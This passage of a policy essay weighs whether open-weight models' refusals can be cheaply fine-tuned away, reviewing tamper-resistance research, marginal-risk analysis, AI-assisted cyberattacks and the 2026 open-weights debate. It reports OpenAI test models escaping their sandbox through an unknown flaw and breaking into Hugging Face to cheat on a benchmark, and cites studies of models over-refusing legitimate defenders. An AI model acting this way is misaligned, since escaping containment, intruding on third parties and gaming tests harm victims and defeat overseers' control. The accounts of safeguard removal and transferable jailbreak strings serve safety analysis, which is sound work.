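Papers proposing such defences often report that the defences withstand thousands or tens of thousands of steps of harmful fine-tuning, where a step is one update of the weights. According to Casper and colleagues, the best defences lasted only several hundred steps when other researchers tested them. In the talk, Casper gave a lower estimate of a few dozen steps, or perhaps a couple of hundred. The UK AI Security Institute likewise found that dozens of examples and a few minutes were enough to undo current methods. It considers leaving dangerous material out of the training data far more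 resistant.

Researchers usually train a defence against a narrow range of attacks and then test it on similar ones. Someone who downloads the model can try a different attack, and small differences in how they fine-tune it can decide whether the defence works. The defence is also fixed once the model is published, and anyone can then study it and keep trying to break it.

Hossain and colleagues applied seven of these defences to three models and found none that reliably resisted tampering while leaving the model useful. Four barely changed the average harmfulness score after malicious tampering on the two post-trained models. The most promising defence, TAR, lowered the score from 0.85 to 0.79 on one model and had no effect on the other two. A version that TAR's inventors had published did somewhat better in the worst case, but it scored about 18% on the general knowledge test, compared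 with about 45% for the undefended model.

Some defences did work against much weaker tampering, in which only a small share of the examples were harmful. Booster cut the harmfulness score of Qwen3-8B from 0.56 to 0.07 after the researchers had tuned it for that purpose. Such methods may help a company that controls its customers' fine-tuning, or protect against accidents, but they didn't withstand someone free to use a stronger attack. Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues later confirmed in *A Few Steps Further* (2026) that such defences mostly delay the loss of refusals.

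Casper and colleagues point out that thousands of steps of fine-tuning may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars, so even a defence that withstood them might not be much of an obstacle. Finding suitable training data could be harder than paying for the computing, but they are unsure how much of a barrier this would be.

### Refusals, harm and values

A refusal rate is the share of requests that a model declines, and it can fall to zero without anyone becoming more dangerous. Many test requests are mild. When Zhan and colleagues tested the original GPT-4, it answered four of 59 "harmful" requests (6.8%). Those four asked for tax advice, an article promoting gambling, and emails advertising payday loans and a multi-level marketing scheme. Most other requests in the set were worse, but a government can't judge how much damage a modified model would do from a rate that counts tax advice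 and bomb-making equally.

An answer to a dangerous question may also be wrong. Dombrowski and colleagues account for this by including accuracy in their measure, which they describe as only a proxy. Their knowledge questions are harmless, and a model that answers them well may still fail at a real weapons problem. Each question also has four options, so random guessing would get a quarter of them right. A model that guessed at random and complied with 95% of dangerous requests would have an effective dangerous capability of about 0.24, even with no relevant knowledge. The measure is better for comparing models than for judging whether any one of them is dangerous.

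Tampering can also damage a model. When Hossain and colleagues dropped their limit on lost ability and looked only for the highest harmfulness score, Qwen3-8B's score on the general knowledge test fell from 59% to 18%. Judged by its refusals, it looked like one of the most dangerous models in the study, but it might have been of little help to anyone. Dombrowski and colleagues found a less obvious loss in their fine-tuned models. Another model typically rated their answers to harmless questions 10 to 30 percentage points lower than before fine-tuning, although their multiple-choice scores had hardly moved. The 2023 studies relied largely on standard tests like these multiple-choice ones to show that modified models had kept their abilities, so they may have overlooked some damage.

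This loss in quality is only limited comfort, because it shrank as models got larger, and another way of removing the safeguards caused almost none. The harmfulness scores above 0.74 also come only from models that had kept most of their general knowledge. Careless removal may ruin a model, but this damage is apparently avoidable. It is less certain how far these results apply to the strongest current models, because the largest model tested had 405 billion parameters, about a seventh as many as Kimi K3.

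The experiments also reveal little about a model's values. Nearly all put harmful requests to a model and checked whether it answered. They didn't test whether the modified model had become more willing to deceive its user, or whether it would still object to a harmful plan that nobody had described as harmful. Henderson and colleagues interpret their results as showing that fine-tuning adds no new bad behaviour and merely "reveals undesirable underlying behaviors". That is plausible for knowledge, but less certain for the willingness to help. Fine-tuning on ten examples of obedience might expose a model's existing indifference to harm, or it might teach a model that had leaned against causing harm to obey instead. The refusal rate would drop to nearly zero in both cases, so researchers can't use it to determine which happened.

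## The case for restricting open release, premise by premise

Cheap removal of refusals is not by itself a reason to keep a model private. The refusals of almost any small open model come off in minutes, and few people want to ban small models. An argument for restricting open release needs five premises:

1. Anyone who has a model's weights can remove its safeguards cheaply.
2. After publishing the weights, the developer can neither take them back nor monitor what people do with them.
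3. Without its safeguards, the model has dangerous abilities.
4. These abilities add real risk beyond what is already available.
5. Restricting release would keep the abilities from people who would misuse them.

The thin-layer view supplies only the premise that safeguards can be removed. Developers can't recall released weights, however deep the safeguards, because people can copy the files. The view holds that alignment leaves the abilities from pretraining intact, which implies that any dangerous abilities survive. It doesn't show that a model without refusals is dangerous, because the model may have no such abilities to begin with, as when it is trained only on children's stories. Fine-tuning experiments can't settle how much risk an ability adds or whether a restriction works. The risk depends on what attackers can already do and how well their targets defend themselves, and the restriction's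 success depends on what other developers publish.

Someone who accepts all five premises must still decide whether preventing the harm justifies the loss of research, competition and privacy that a restriction would cause.

### Who has made the argument

In February 2023, Meta let approved researchers download its language model LLaMA. Within days the full model was on BitTorrent, a file-sharing network. On June 6, Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, the chair and ranking member of the Senate's subcommittee on privacy and technology, sent Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, a letter (U.S. Senate, 2023). They objected that anyone could now use LLaMA "without monitoring or oversight", and that open models, once public, "will always be available to bad actors". They argued that, at least for now, companies can update and control closed models more effectively.

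The senators' case rests on the inability to recall or monitor a released model. They complained that Meta had given LLaMA hardly any safeguards, not that people could remove them. When asked for a note impersonating someone's son who needed money, ChatGPT refused and LLaMA wrote it. LLaMA was a base model, so it had no refusal training to remove.

The senators cited little evidence of harm in their letter to Meta. People had used LLaMA to automate conversations on Tinder, and a Stanford chatbot built on it had given out wrong information. The senators acknowledged that the full extent of possible abuse was still unknown, that open models help research and competition, and that criminals had already used ChatGPT, a closed model, for malware and phishing. They asked whether Meta had considered offering access through its own servers instead, and whether it had a policy on which models were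 too capable to release, but they did not ask it to stop publishing models. Even so, experts told VentureBeat that the letter threatened the open-source AI community.

Later that year, Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) made a much fuller argument in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, beginning with the removal of safeguards. They wrote that users can get around any safeguard in a published model, and that "No methods currently exist to reliably prevent this." Users can also fine-tune the model to add or strengthen dangerous abilities. A developer therefore can't assume that a model that behaved safely in tests will still do so after release, and there is no "undo" function if it doesn't.

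Seger and colleagues wrote that arguably no model of 2023 had yet crossed the threshold for the most extreme risks. Their case for restriction concerned models likely to appear soon. They argued that developers should keep some of these closed "at least initially", until society is more resilient or safeguards improve. In the meantime, developers could release models in stages or give researchers and auditors controlled access. They also wanted governments to enforce safety measures through licensing, liability or fines when the stakes are high enough.

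Bengio and colleagues, in the 2026 *International AI Safety Report*, agree that safeguards are "much easier to remove" from open-weight models and that release is irreversible. But they are more cautious about the consequences. Many users lack the skill or motive to remove safeguards, so their concern is with highly motivated attackers, and they describe the added risk of a release as complex to estimate. The report makes no policy recommendations, but it says developers should assess a model's risks, including what it could do after malicious fine-tuning, before publishing it.

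### Removal, recall and monitoring

The premise that safeguards can be removed holds for refusals, but it is much weaker when the safeguard is that the model never acquired the relevant knowledge. A developer that relies on this second kind of safeguard could reject the premise.

Toh and Jain (2026) argue in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* that, because alignment is easy to remove, a safety evaluation of a released model is weak evidence of how safe its derivatives are. Other people will fine-tune the model, merge it with other models or connect it to tools, and nobody has to test the results before using them. The derivatives drift further from the evaluated model with each round of modification.

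This is true of evaluations that leave the refusals in place, but a developer can also make a harmful version of its model before release and test that. *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, by Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, describes how OpenAI did this with gpt-oss. If a skilled team tries hard to make a model dangerous and fails, most derivative models will probably not be dangerous either. The result becomes less reliable over time, because later users will have better tools and training data than the testers had.

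The premise that a developer can't recall released weights is hard to dispute, but the premise that it can't monitor their use is less certain. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, point out that people run open models on their own computers, on rented general-purpose servers, and through companies that host particular models for customers. A hosting company knows which model each customer is using, so a developer could arrange with it to watch for misuse. Few people can run the largest models on their own machines, so many users will probably go to such a company. But an attacker who wants to avoid attention can rent general-purpose servers instead, so this monitoring would mostly catch careless people.

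Irreversibility also matters more for some threats than for others. A published model that can find flaws in today's software becomes less useful to attackers as software makers fix those flaws, at least against organisations that install the updates. The human immune system can't be updated in the same way, so a model that gives good advice on pathogens would stay dangerous for longer.

### Dangerous abilities

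In 2023, Seger and colleagues thought the threshold was still ahead. It is now much closer, and developers may have passed it in some areas. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because they could not rule out through testing that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. Open models have trailed closed ones by only months, so the best open models of late 2026 may well have reached that level too, unless their developers removed the relevant knowledge.

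The evidence about open models is more direct for hacking. Lawfare describes an independent evaluation of Kimi 2.5, a Chinese open model released in late January 2026. The evaluators found it weaker at finding and exploiting flaws than Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, closed models released only about two months earlier, but competitive with them on structured cybersecurity tasks. The newer Kimi K3.1 Pro remained good at exploiting software flaws despite Moonshot's cuts to its training data. The UK's AI Security Institute has warned that open models could soon have cyber abilities similar to those of Anthropic's Mythos, according to MLex's *Cyber risks sharpen as open-source AI closes gap with frontier models*.

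Supporters of restriction still have to establish the premise for each model. OpenAI reported that its maliciously fine-tuned versions of gpt-oss did not reach its thresholds for high capability. If that is right, the case for restriction failed for gpt-oss when it was released in August 2025, even though users have since published hundreds of versions with the refusals removed.

Seger and colleagues raise two complications. The first is that fine-tuning can give a model abilities it lacked at release, though they accept that this is harder than removing a filter, because the attacker must put together suitable training data and have the computing power and expertise to use it. The second is that an open model can help people attack closed ones. In 2023, researchers used the weights of two open models to construct strings of characters that made those models obey harmful requests, and the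 same strings worked on GPT-4, Bard and Claude. An open model with no dangerous abilities could therefore help someone get past the refusals of a model that has them, and tests of the open model's own abilities would miss this risk.

### Measuring the added risk

Open models and libraries can both give accurate information about pathogens that cause pandemics. Kapoor and colleagues account for such alternatives by assessing marginal risk, which they define as the additional risk to society from an open model compared with closed models, older technologies such as web search, or some other baseline. Their six-step framework is based on how security engineers analyse threats. They applied it to automated vulnerability detection, in which software searches other software for security flaws.

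The analyst first identifies the threat by saying who the attackers are, what resources they have and how they would use the model. Here the attackers could be lone hackers, small groups or states, all looking for a flaw that would let them into a system.

Software is already at risk of attack without open models. Attackers have long used programs that feed unexpected input to software until something breaks, and free toolkits that automate parts of the search for flaws. They also have a natural advantage, because they need only one flaw that works, while a defender has to deal with all of them.

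The analyst then notes that organisations already protect their systems in several layers, so that one flaw doesn't expose everything. They can also run the same detection tools as attackers and fix what they find, and many companies pay outsiders to report flaws.

The analyst then asks what evidence there is that open models add to the risk. In February 2024, Kapoor and colleagues knew of no case in which a malicious user had successfully automated vulnerability detection with an open model. Sellers on the dark web advertised such tools, but it was unclear whether the tools used open models. Closed models would not necessarily be safer. Security staff routinely look for flaws too, so a company that monitors its customers may struggle to tell them from attackers.

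The fifth step is to consider how easily defenders could adapt to any new risk. Language models can extend the reach of older testing tools, monitor running systems for signs of a break-in and help explain what a piece of malware does. Defenders also have better access to their own systems than attackers do, so they get more from the same technology.

Finally, the analyst states the assumptions behind the result. Kapoor and colleagues assumed that defenders would keep their better access to the best detection tools and invest in using them, and that better models would not dramatically change the balance between attack and defence. On these assumptions, they judged the marginal risk to be low.

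Kapoor and colleagues came to a very different result for fake sexual images of real people, where they called the marginal risk considerable. Photoshop had made such images possible for years, but a fine-tuned open model let someone with no skill produce them of a specific person, on a laptop or even a phone. There were documented victims, and good defences seemed hard to find.

Kapoor and colleagues also applied the framework to seven earlier studies of misuse, each on a different threat, and found six of the analyses incomplete, including the discussion of cyberattacks by Seger and colleagues. An incomplete analysis can still reach the right conclusion, as they stress, but it doesn't by itself show that open models increase the risk.

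Kapoor and colleagues cited two 2024 studies on biological weapons in which access to a language model gave people no significant advantage over the internet in finding the information needed for an attack. Those results are no longer reassuring, given what developers found in their own tests a year later. Kapoor and colleagues also suggested that information may not be the main obstacle to an attack, in which case measures at a later stage might achieve more. Bengio and colleagues list one such measure, screening orders for synthetic DNA.

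The comparison with a library also leaves out who can use the information. *Cybersecurity and the Gap Between Skill and Ability*, published on Schneier on Security, argues that many doctors know how to poison someone without leaving a trace, but hardly any do it, because the long training that teaches the skill also teaches a moral code. An AI adviser gives people the ability without the training. On this view, a model can add a great deal of risk even if every fact it contains is already in print.

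The choice of baseline can also change the result. According to Özcan and colleagues, OpenAI concluded that gpt-oss was not substantially more dangerous than existing models, open or closed. But the developer of a closed model can monitor its use and ban customers, so an attacker could prefer an open model that is no more capable. Comparing an open model with closed ones can therefore make its release look safer than it is.

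Another problem with comparing each release to existing models is that those models include earlier open releases. Bengio and colleagues warn that small increases in risk can add up to a large one. Suppose ten successive releases each raise the risk of some harm by 5% over the previous level. Each developer could fairly call its own contribution small, but the risk would have risen by 63% overall.

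Kapoor and colleagues do not present the framework as a complete guide to release decisions. It provides no way to weigh benefits against risks, and it covers only threats people have already thought of.

### What attackers are using

The 2024 result for vulnerability detection depended largely on the absence of known cases. In 2025, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre predicted that this would change. It thought most threat groups, other than the most capable states, would almost certainly focus on using or adapting commercial and open-source models. In July 2026, Axios' *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier* reported that better open models were giving attackers more options outside monitored services. Underground markets were also selling custom models and jailbroken ones, whose rules users have bypassed.

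The NCSC has since observed the change itself. Its November 24 post, *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, describes "a marked rise" since September in AI-assisted cyberattacks on organisations in several sectors, as reported in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026). The attackers use agent frameworks, programs that let a language model plan and carry out an attack by running ordinary hacking tools. Security testers originally developed these frameworks to probe systems with permission. One of them, Artex, was reportedly used in an attack on the European Commission in October.

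The agency attributes the low cost of the attacks largely to the wide availability of the frameworks "combined with cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". These resellers sell unauthorised access to closed models that run on a company's servers. The agency gives no figures for how many attackers used open models and how many used resellers. If most used resellers, restricting open release would have done little to stop the rise.

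It is also unclear whether the attackers had to remove any refusals. A request to probe a network for weaknesses looks much the same from a criminal as from a security tester, so they may not have needed to. If so, the thin-layer view has little to do with these attacks, even if it is accurate, and a model with much more durable refusals might have been just as useful to the attackers.

The largest gap concerns what would have happened without AI. The NCSC found that the attackers exploited no new kinds of weakness and that their tools gave them nothing a typical attacker couldn't already get. They did gain speed, persistence and lower cost, which still increases risk, because an attacker who can probe thousands of organisations will find more victims than one who has to choose a few. But some of these attackers would have broken into the same systems by hand, and a count of AI-assisted attacks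 includes those cases too. Three weeks earlier, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) had reported that experts saw a surge in the discovery of software flaws but no matching rise in their exploitation. Both reports could be correct if AI at first replaced manual work in attacks more than it added new attacks.

The evidence on defence is mixed. The NCSC believes that good security practice would have prevented nearly everything it has seen, and the current frameworks are noisy and easy to detect. But David Chismon, who co-wrote its post, expects AI to help attackers more than defenders in the short term, because automated defences are not yet mature enough to rely on. His view casts doubt on Kapoor and colleagues' assumption that the balance would hold, so their low estimate for 2024 is no longer a safe guide to cyberattacks in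 general. Open models probably add some risk of such attacks now, but nobody has published a good estimate of how much.

Better evidence will be hard to get because much of what is known about criminal use of AI comes from companies that monitor their own services. The law firm Mishcon de Reya points out that Anthropic's reports on misuse, for example, cover only Anthropic's models. More sophisticated attackers may choose open models to avoid being watched, so the reports probably understate what they do. When an attacker runs a model privately, investigators may find the damage without learning which model was involved.

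A catastrophic attack would have victims whether or not anyone could identify the model used, so several years without one are some evidence that the open models of those years were not enough to make such attacks easy. They are much weaker evidence about the stronger models that developers are publishing now. Özcan and colleagues wrote in July 2025 that nobody had yet seen widespread catastrophic misuse of open models and that this was no evidence of safety, which goes a little too far.

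### Other developers and other routes

Restricting a model's release keeps an ability from attackers only if they can't get it elsewhere, and models that make fake sexual images are already available. Kapoor and colleagues found that people would continue to make these images with existing models even if every future model had perfect safeguards. They recommended acting against specially adapted models and the websites that spread the images. Open models can therefore add considerable risk in an area where restricting new releases would achieve very little.

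For more advanced abilities, the main difficulty is that developers don't act together. Within weeks of OpenAI's release of gpt-oss, the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Alibaba published models of similar capability without presenting comparable safety evaluations. Özcan and colleagues write in their 2025 report that one company can freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous. The essay on the gap between skill and ability, which argues for taking AI advisers seriously, also predicts that guardrails at the large AI companies won't work in the long run because smaller, cheaper open models will do the same things.

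If Amazon had kept Ergo private in late 2026, attackers could still have downloaded Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model of similar overall ability. A rule that applied only to American companies would therefore have done little to keep capable models from attackers, and American researchers and businesses would have had to rely more on Chinese models.

The premise is much stronger for a model that is ahead of every open one. If Anthropic published the weights of Claude Fable 5.2, attackers would gain abilities that no open model now offers. Keeping the weights private delays this until an open model catches up, probably within months, and defenders can use that time to fix software flaws. Richard Horne, the head of the NCSC, said in November that the Linux project alone had fixed more than a thousand flaws in one month, and that AI was helping people find and fix them faster than ever. The same delay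 would probably help less against biological threats, where new vaccines and better screening of DNA orders can take years.

Seger and colleagues asked for little more than a delay when they wrote that some models should stay closed at first. The premise then becomes that restriction delays misuse, which is easier to defend than the claim that it prevents misuse. This premise supports holding back leading models for a time, but it gives much less reason to hold back a model that attackers can already replace.

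Withholding a model's weights does not stop every attacker from using the model, either. Resellers offer illicit access to closed models, and LLaMA's weights leaked soon after Meta shared them with a large group of approved researchers. Seger and colleagues expected leaks to be frequent. However, as of December 2025, Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed public case of anyone stealing a model's weights, so companies that share their weights with nobody seem to have protected them better than Meta did.

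If every developer points to a rival's model to show that its own adds little risk, each can be right while the abilities of open models keep rising. An agreement among the leading developers could slow that rise, and a restriction that looks pointless for one company might be worthwhile if all of them adopted it. Toh and Jain propose that national AI safety institutes decide who may use models at each level of capability, with an international standards body setting common criteria. Since the strongest open models are Chinese, such a system would need China's participation to have much effect on what attackers can download.

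## How supporters of open release use the same view

Many supporters of open release accept that people can remove an open model's safeguards, and they treat this as a reason for openness. They argue that if safety training can't control a determined user, governments should punish harmful uses and strengthen the defenses of likely targets. Some add that users should decide which values a model follows. More recently, some have argued that refusals mostly hinder honest people, especially those who defend computer systems.

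### Governing uses and building defences

In July 2026, the chipmaker Nvidia brought together a group of companies to share open security tools. Nvidia's founding announcement, *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance*, acknowledges that people can modify open models to remove their guardrails, but argues that safety depends on much more than the model. An AI agent also includes the software around the model, which determines what accounts the agent can use, what it may do, and who checks its logs. Nvidia wants open release combined with rules against malicious use, rigorous evaluation and quick repair of software flaws.

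Permissions and logs protect a company from mistakes by its own agents. But an attacker also chooses the software around the model, and will leave these controls out. Only the target's own protections work against an attacker. A bank, for example, can limit how much damage any one stolen password can do. The argument is therefore strongest where targets can improve their protections quickly.

A policy of building defences also depends on timing. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes the lag between closed and open models as time for defenders to prepare, which they would lose if developers published the weights of the strongest models on the first day. The policy may therefore work best when the leading models stay closed for a while.

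### Users who choose a model's values

Makers of "uncensored" models have argued since 2023 that a model's owner should decide how it behaves. In *Uncensored Models*, Hartford compares a model to a toaster, a car and a knife, which all do what their owner wants, and writes, "It's my computer, it should do what I want." Hartford also makes the technical argument that people who want to build their own alignment need to start from a model that follows instructions but has no alignment yet.

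Watson, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) make a milder case in *Choice Vectors*. They write that alignment is not "one-size-fits-all", because even a polite and friendly model can misjudge a person's situation or local customs. They propose a way for individuals to fine-tune a model to their own preferences.

Hartford's comparison is persuasive when only the user is affected. A novelist may want a model that will write a violent scene, and a company has no obvious reason to prevent that. The comparison is much weaker for help with a weapon, since owning a car doesn't entitle anyone to drive it into a crowd. Users can also change many of a model's values while keeping its refusals about pathogens, so the argument for personal alignment doesn't justify removing every safeguard.

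The technical argument depends on a model being neutral once its safeguards are removed. Fafuła's betting experiment gives some reason to doubt this, because deleting the refusal direction also changed decisions unrelated to refusal. Users who build on an uncensored model may end up with tendencies in it that nobody chose.

### Refusals and defenders

People who defend computer networks ask many of the same questions as people who attack them. For example, a defender who finds an unfamiliar program on a server needs to know how malware hides, and so does someone writing malware.

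Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026), in *Defensive Refusal Bias*, measured how often models refuse defenders for this reason. They analysed 2,390 conversations from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, where student teams protect live systems from professional attackers, so every request was legitimate. The three models, all from 2024, refused 12.2% of the requests overall. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5%, GPT-4o 10.2%, and Llama 3.3, the only open model, 6.6%. Together, the models refused 43.8% of requests about securing a system's settings and 34.3% of those about analysing malware.

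Explaining the situation seemed to make refusals more likely. The models refused 21.8% of requests in which students mentioned that they had permission or were on the defending team, and 11.6% of the others. When the researchers removed these statements from the same requests, the refusal rate fell to 13.7%. Attackers often claim to be security researchers, and the models may have learned to treat that claim as suspicious.

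These figures probably overstate how often the students got no help, because Campbell and colleagues also counted vague answers and advice to consult a professional as refusals. The models are also old now. The researchers work at Scale AI, which later signed the industry letter in favour of open models, but this is no reason to doubt the counts.

If the thin-layer view is right and these refusals are easy to remove, they inconvenience defenders more than competent attackers. Campbell and colleagues point out that an attacker can choose a model without refusals or fine-tune them away, while a defender whose employer allows only approved tools has to put up with them. Refusals may still stop attackers who lack the skill to remove them or don't know where to find a modified model, but the study didn't measure how many such attackers there are.

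### The breach of Hugging Face

In July 2026, Hugging Face, the site that hosts most open models, became the best-known example of this problem. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (July 16, 2026) describes how an autonomous AI agent broke into part of the company's internal systems over a weekend and reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. The company found no sign that anyone had tampered with the public models on its site.

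To find out what the agent had done, staff needed to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events. They first tried leading models through commercial services, but the providers' guardrails blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands. They then ran GLM-5.2, the open model from Z.ai, on their own machines, and did in hours what would usually take days. Running the model locally also kept the passwords and other secrets in the log inside the company.

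Hugging Face did not yet know whose model had attacked it. On July 21, OpenAI (2026) announced that the attackers were its own models: GPT-5.6 Sol, which it had released in June, and a more capable research prototype. OpenAI had been testing them on a hacking benchmark, with reduced refusals and without its usual filters, to measure their maximum capabilities. The test environment had no direct internet access, but the models found a previously unknown flaw in the software that connected it to the outside and got online. They inferred that Hugging Face might hold the benchmark's solutions and broke in to cheat on the test. OpenAI confirmed that Hugging Face was already containing the attack and reconstructing it with open models when the two companies' teams made contact.

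*Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model* (Forlini, 2026) quotes David Sacks, an outside adviser to the White House on AI, as saying, "The guardrails actually impaired defensive security." Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, whose business depends on open models, told Forlini that defenders can't have tools that refuse to examine malicious code during an attack. The company's own disclosure is more restrained. It states that the episode "is not an argument against safety measures on hosted models" and advises defenders to have a capable model ready on their own machines before an attack.

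The incident shows why a defender might need a capable model to run privately, but it is weak evidence that defenders need to be able to strip a model's refusals. The obstacle was a set of guardrails on hosted services, and Hugging Face didn't mention having to remove any refusals from GLM-5.2. When AISI tested the hacking skills of recent open models, including GLM-5.2, the models' safeguards hardly interfered.

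Closed developers can also help defenders by checking who they are and giving them a less restricted service. OpenAI added Hugging Face to such a programme after the breach. This can work well for organisations that enrol in advance, but they still have to send their logs to another company.

The attack can support either side. Keeping the weights of OpenAI's models private did not protect a third party from them. But the models attacked after OpenAI had reduced their refusals and left the filters off. If a company published the weights of an equally capable model, anyone with enough computing power could reduce its refusals and run it without filters.

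### Kimi K3 and the threat of a ban

Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on July 16, the day of Hugging Face's disclosure, and promised to publish the weights by July 27. According to Lawfare, the model came third on one general index of AI ability, second on another, and first in a comparison of models that write code for websites. Moonshot said the model "still trails the most powerful proprietary models".

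The launch revived an old argument inside the American government. Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) reported that in 2025 officials had considered putting several Chinese AI companies on a trade blacklist, which would have cut off American access to them without a licence. They had also considered making American companies that host Chinese models liable for security breaches. Colleagues who feared that regulation would stifle innovation stopped both plans, but some of them had since left, and support for a ban was growing again.

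That week, officials accused Moonshot of copying Anthropic's Fable model through distillation, or training one model on the outputs of another. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said sanctions would be "on the table" for companies that steal technology in this way. But the administration also defended open models in general, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026).

On July 23, British and American government testers published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of 32 steps, while the strongest American models completed 28.5. In another test, involving 41 flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser, the American models gained the most serious kind of control in an average of 20 cases and Kimi K3 in none. The testers had switched off the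 American models' safeguards for the comparison. They found that Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting attacks, so there were few effective safeguards to remove for this kind of work.

Moonshot published the weights on July 27, as promised. They take up 1.56 terabytes, according to *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* (Willison, 2026). The licence requires large companies that sell access to models to make a separate agreement with Moonshot before using Kimi K3 commercially.

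### The letter and Anthropic's reply

On July 24, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and 22 other companies and organisations published an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). Constantin (2026) noted the same day, in *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't*, that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had not signed. OpenAI and Google signed over the weekend. By August 3 the letter had more than 270 signatories, not including Anthropic.

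Most of the letter is about economics. The signatories argue that open weights let small companies and universities use advanced AI without training their own models, increase competition, and keep customers from depending on a single supplier. They concede that developers lose control of the weights they publish and that modified versions are "difficult to trace or reverse". But they argue that closed models can also be breached or misused, and can fail without outsiders noticing. They ask policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions" and to tie protections to "real and demonstrated harms".

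Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, replied on July 27 that the company had never advocated a ban on open models. He called those without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He argued that banning American businesses from using open models would be pointless because legitimate businesses are unlikely to carry out cyberattacks or biological attacks. He asked instead for tighter controls on chips, a crackdown on large-scale distillation, and mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* (2026) takes a similar position and suggests letting a model onto the American market only if it passes safety tests.

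The two sides differ most on safeguards. The signatories claim that a broad community of researchers can examine an open model, find its weaknesses and "develop safeguards". Amodei replies that openness is at least as likely to make safeguards harder to develop as easier. He thinks open models may be riskier because developers find it very hard to put guardrails on them or monitor their use, and because nobody can withdraw them. But he mentions research on modular training as one possible way to make open models safer, and writes that the size of the risk "should emerge from testing, rather than be decided in advance".

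The threat of a ban receded. After the outcry from Silicon Valley, the administration turned to making American models more competitive, according to New York Times reporting summarised in The Decoder's *Silicon Valley's rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*. The administration's framework for pre-release reviews of new models is voluntary and covers only closed models. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reported in August that the question of Chinese open models was still far from resolved.

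### Commercial interests

Both sides had money at stake. Nvidia sells the chips that run open models, so more open models mean more customers. Those customers matter more now that OpenAI and Anthropic, two of Nvidia's big customers, are trying to depend on it less. Replit, which also signed the letter, builds its service on other companies' models, so it gains when they get cheaper. In *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* (Forlini, 2026), Replit's president says everyone in the industry would welcome some "price pressure".

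Anthropic and OpenAI make their money by selling access to closed models, and in July both were preparing to sell shares to the public. A free model of nearly the same quality threatens their prices. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* says a company's business model can help predict its position on open weights.

Commercial interest doesn't predict every company's position. OpenAI and Google signed the letter although both sell mostly closed models. Forlini suggests that OpenAI may have feared that the government would decide which models companies can offer. That fear was realistic because in June the administration had blocked distribution of two Anthropic models and asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6 Sol. Amodei argued against a ban that he admitted would protect American AI companies from competition.

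Accounts differ on what Anthropic did in private. According to The Decoder's summary of the New York Times reporting, OpenAI and Anthropic both pressed for restrictions on Chinese rivals on national security grounds. Amodei's denial concerns a ban on open-weight models. A company can oppose such a ban while asking for sanctions or limits on particular Chinese firms, so both accounts may be true. Mandatory testing could also burden Anthropic's competitors, although Anthropic would have to pass the same tests.

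### What evidence could settle

There is some evidence for and against the claim that openness leads to better safeguards. Researchers needed model weights to study how to remove refusals and how to make them harder to remove, so they did much of this work on open models, which supports the signatories. But when other teams tested the best of the resulting defences, fine-tuning broke them within a few hundred steps, which supports Amodei's point that guardrails are hard to apply to open models. The signatories would have a much stronger case if outside researchers developed a safeguard that independent teams tried for months to remove and could not.

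The letter also relies on a comparison with open-source software, where many people find and repair flaws. The comparison is only partly apt, because people install security fixes to protect themselves. A model's refusals protect other people from the user, and the users most likely to cause harm have the strongest reason to remove them.

Whether attackers or defenders gain more from a capable open model probably depends on the field. Amodei gives the example of biology, where a sufficiently capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon with widely available materials, while defending against it would take years even in the best case. In cybersecurity, Hugging Face's use of GLM-5.2 is a real example of an open model helping a defender. But Kimi K3 completed all 32 steps of the simulated network attack in one of ten attempts, and UK AISI and CAISI concluded that it could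 attack small, weakly defended company systems on its own if someone told it to and gave it initial access. Neither case shows whether attackers or defenders gain more.

It would help to know how quickly attackers exploit new flaws and how quickly organisations repair them before and after a strong open release. Researchers could also run exercises in which attackers and defenders both have the same model. The simulated network that the British and American testers used for Kimi K3 had no active defenders, so their result is little help in judging the balance between attack and defence. The tests that Amodei wants before release would have a similar limit if they measured only what a model can do, because the balance also depends on how many defenders use the model and how well they use it.

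The harm that refusals do to defenders is easier to measure. Someone could repeat the study by Campbell and colleagues with current models and professional security staff, and record how much time the staff lose to each refusal. A comparison with vetted access to closed models would show whether defenders need open weights or just fewer restrictions.

Even with all this evidence, the two sides might still disagree about who bears the burden of proof. If governments wait for demonstrated harm, as the signatories prefer, they may learn that a model is dangerous only when nobody can withdraw it. If they require tests first, whoever sets the tests gains power over which models the public can have. Amodei would limit that power by testing only the most capable models. The signatories also worry about leaving advanced AI in the hands of a few companies, and safety tests can't determine how much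 that concern should count.

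## Laws that judge a model without its safeguards

Lawmakers in Washington, California and Brussels accepted early that they also had to judge a model without its refusals, and since 2023 they have written this into definitions and developers' duties. They found it harder to decide who is responsible for a model after someone else modifies it, and mostly relied on thresholds of computing power, although removing refusals takes very little of it.

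### The 2023 executive order

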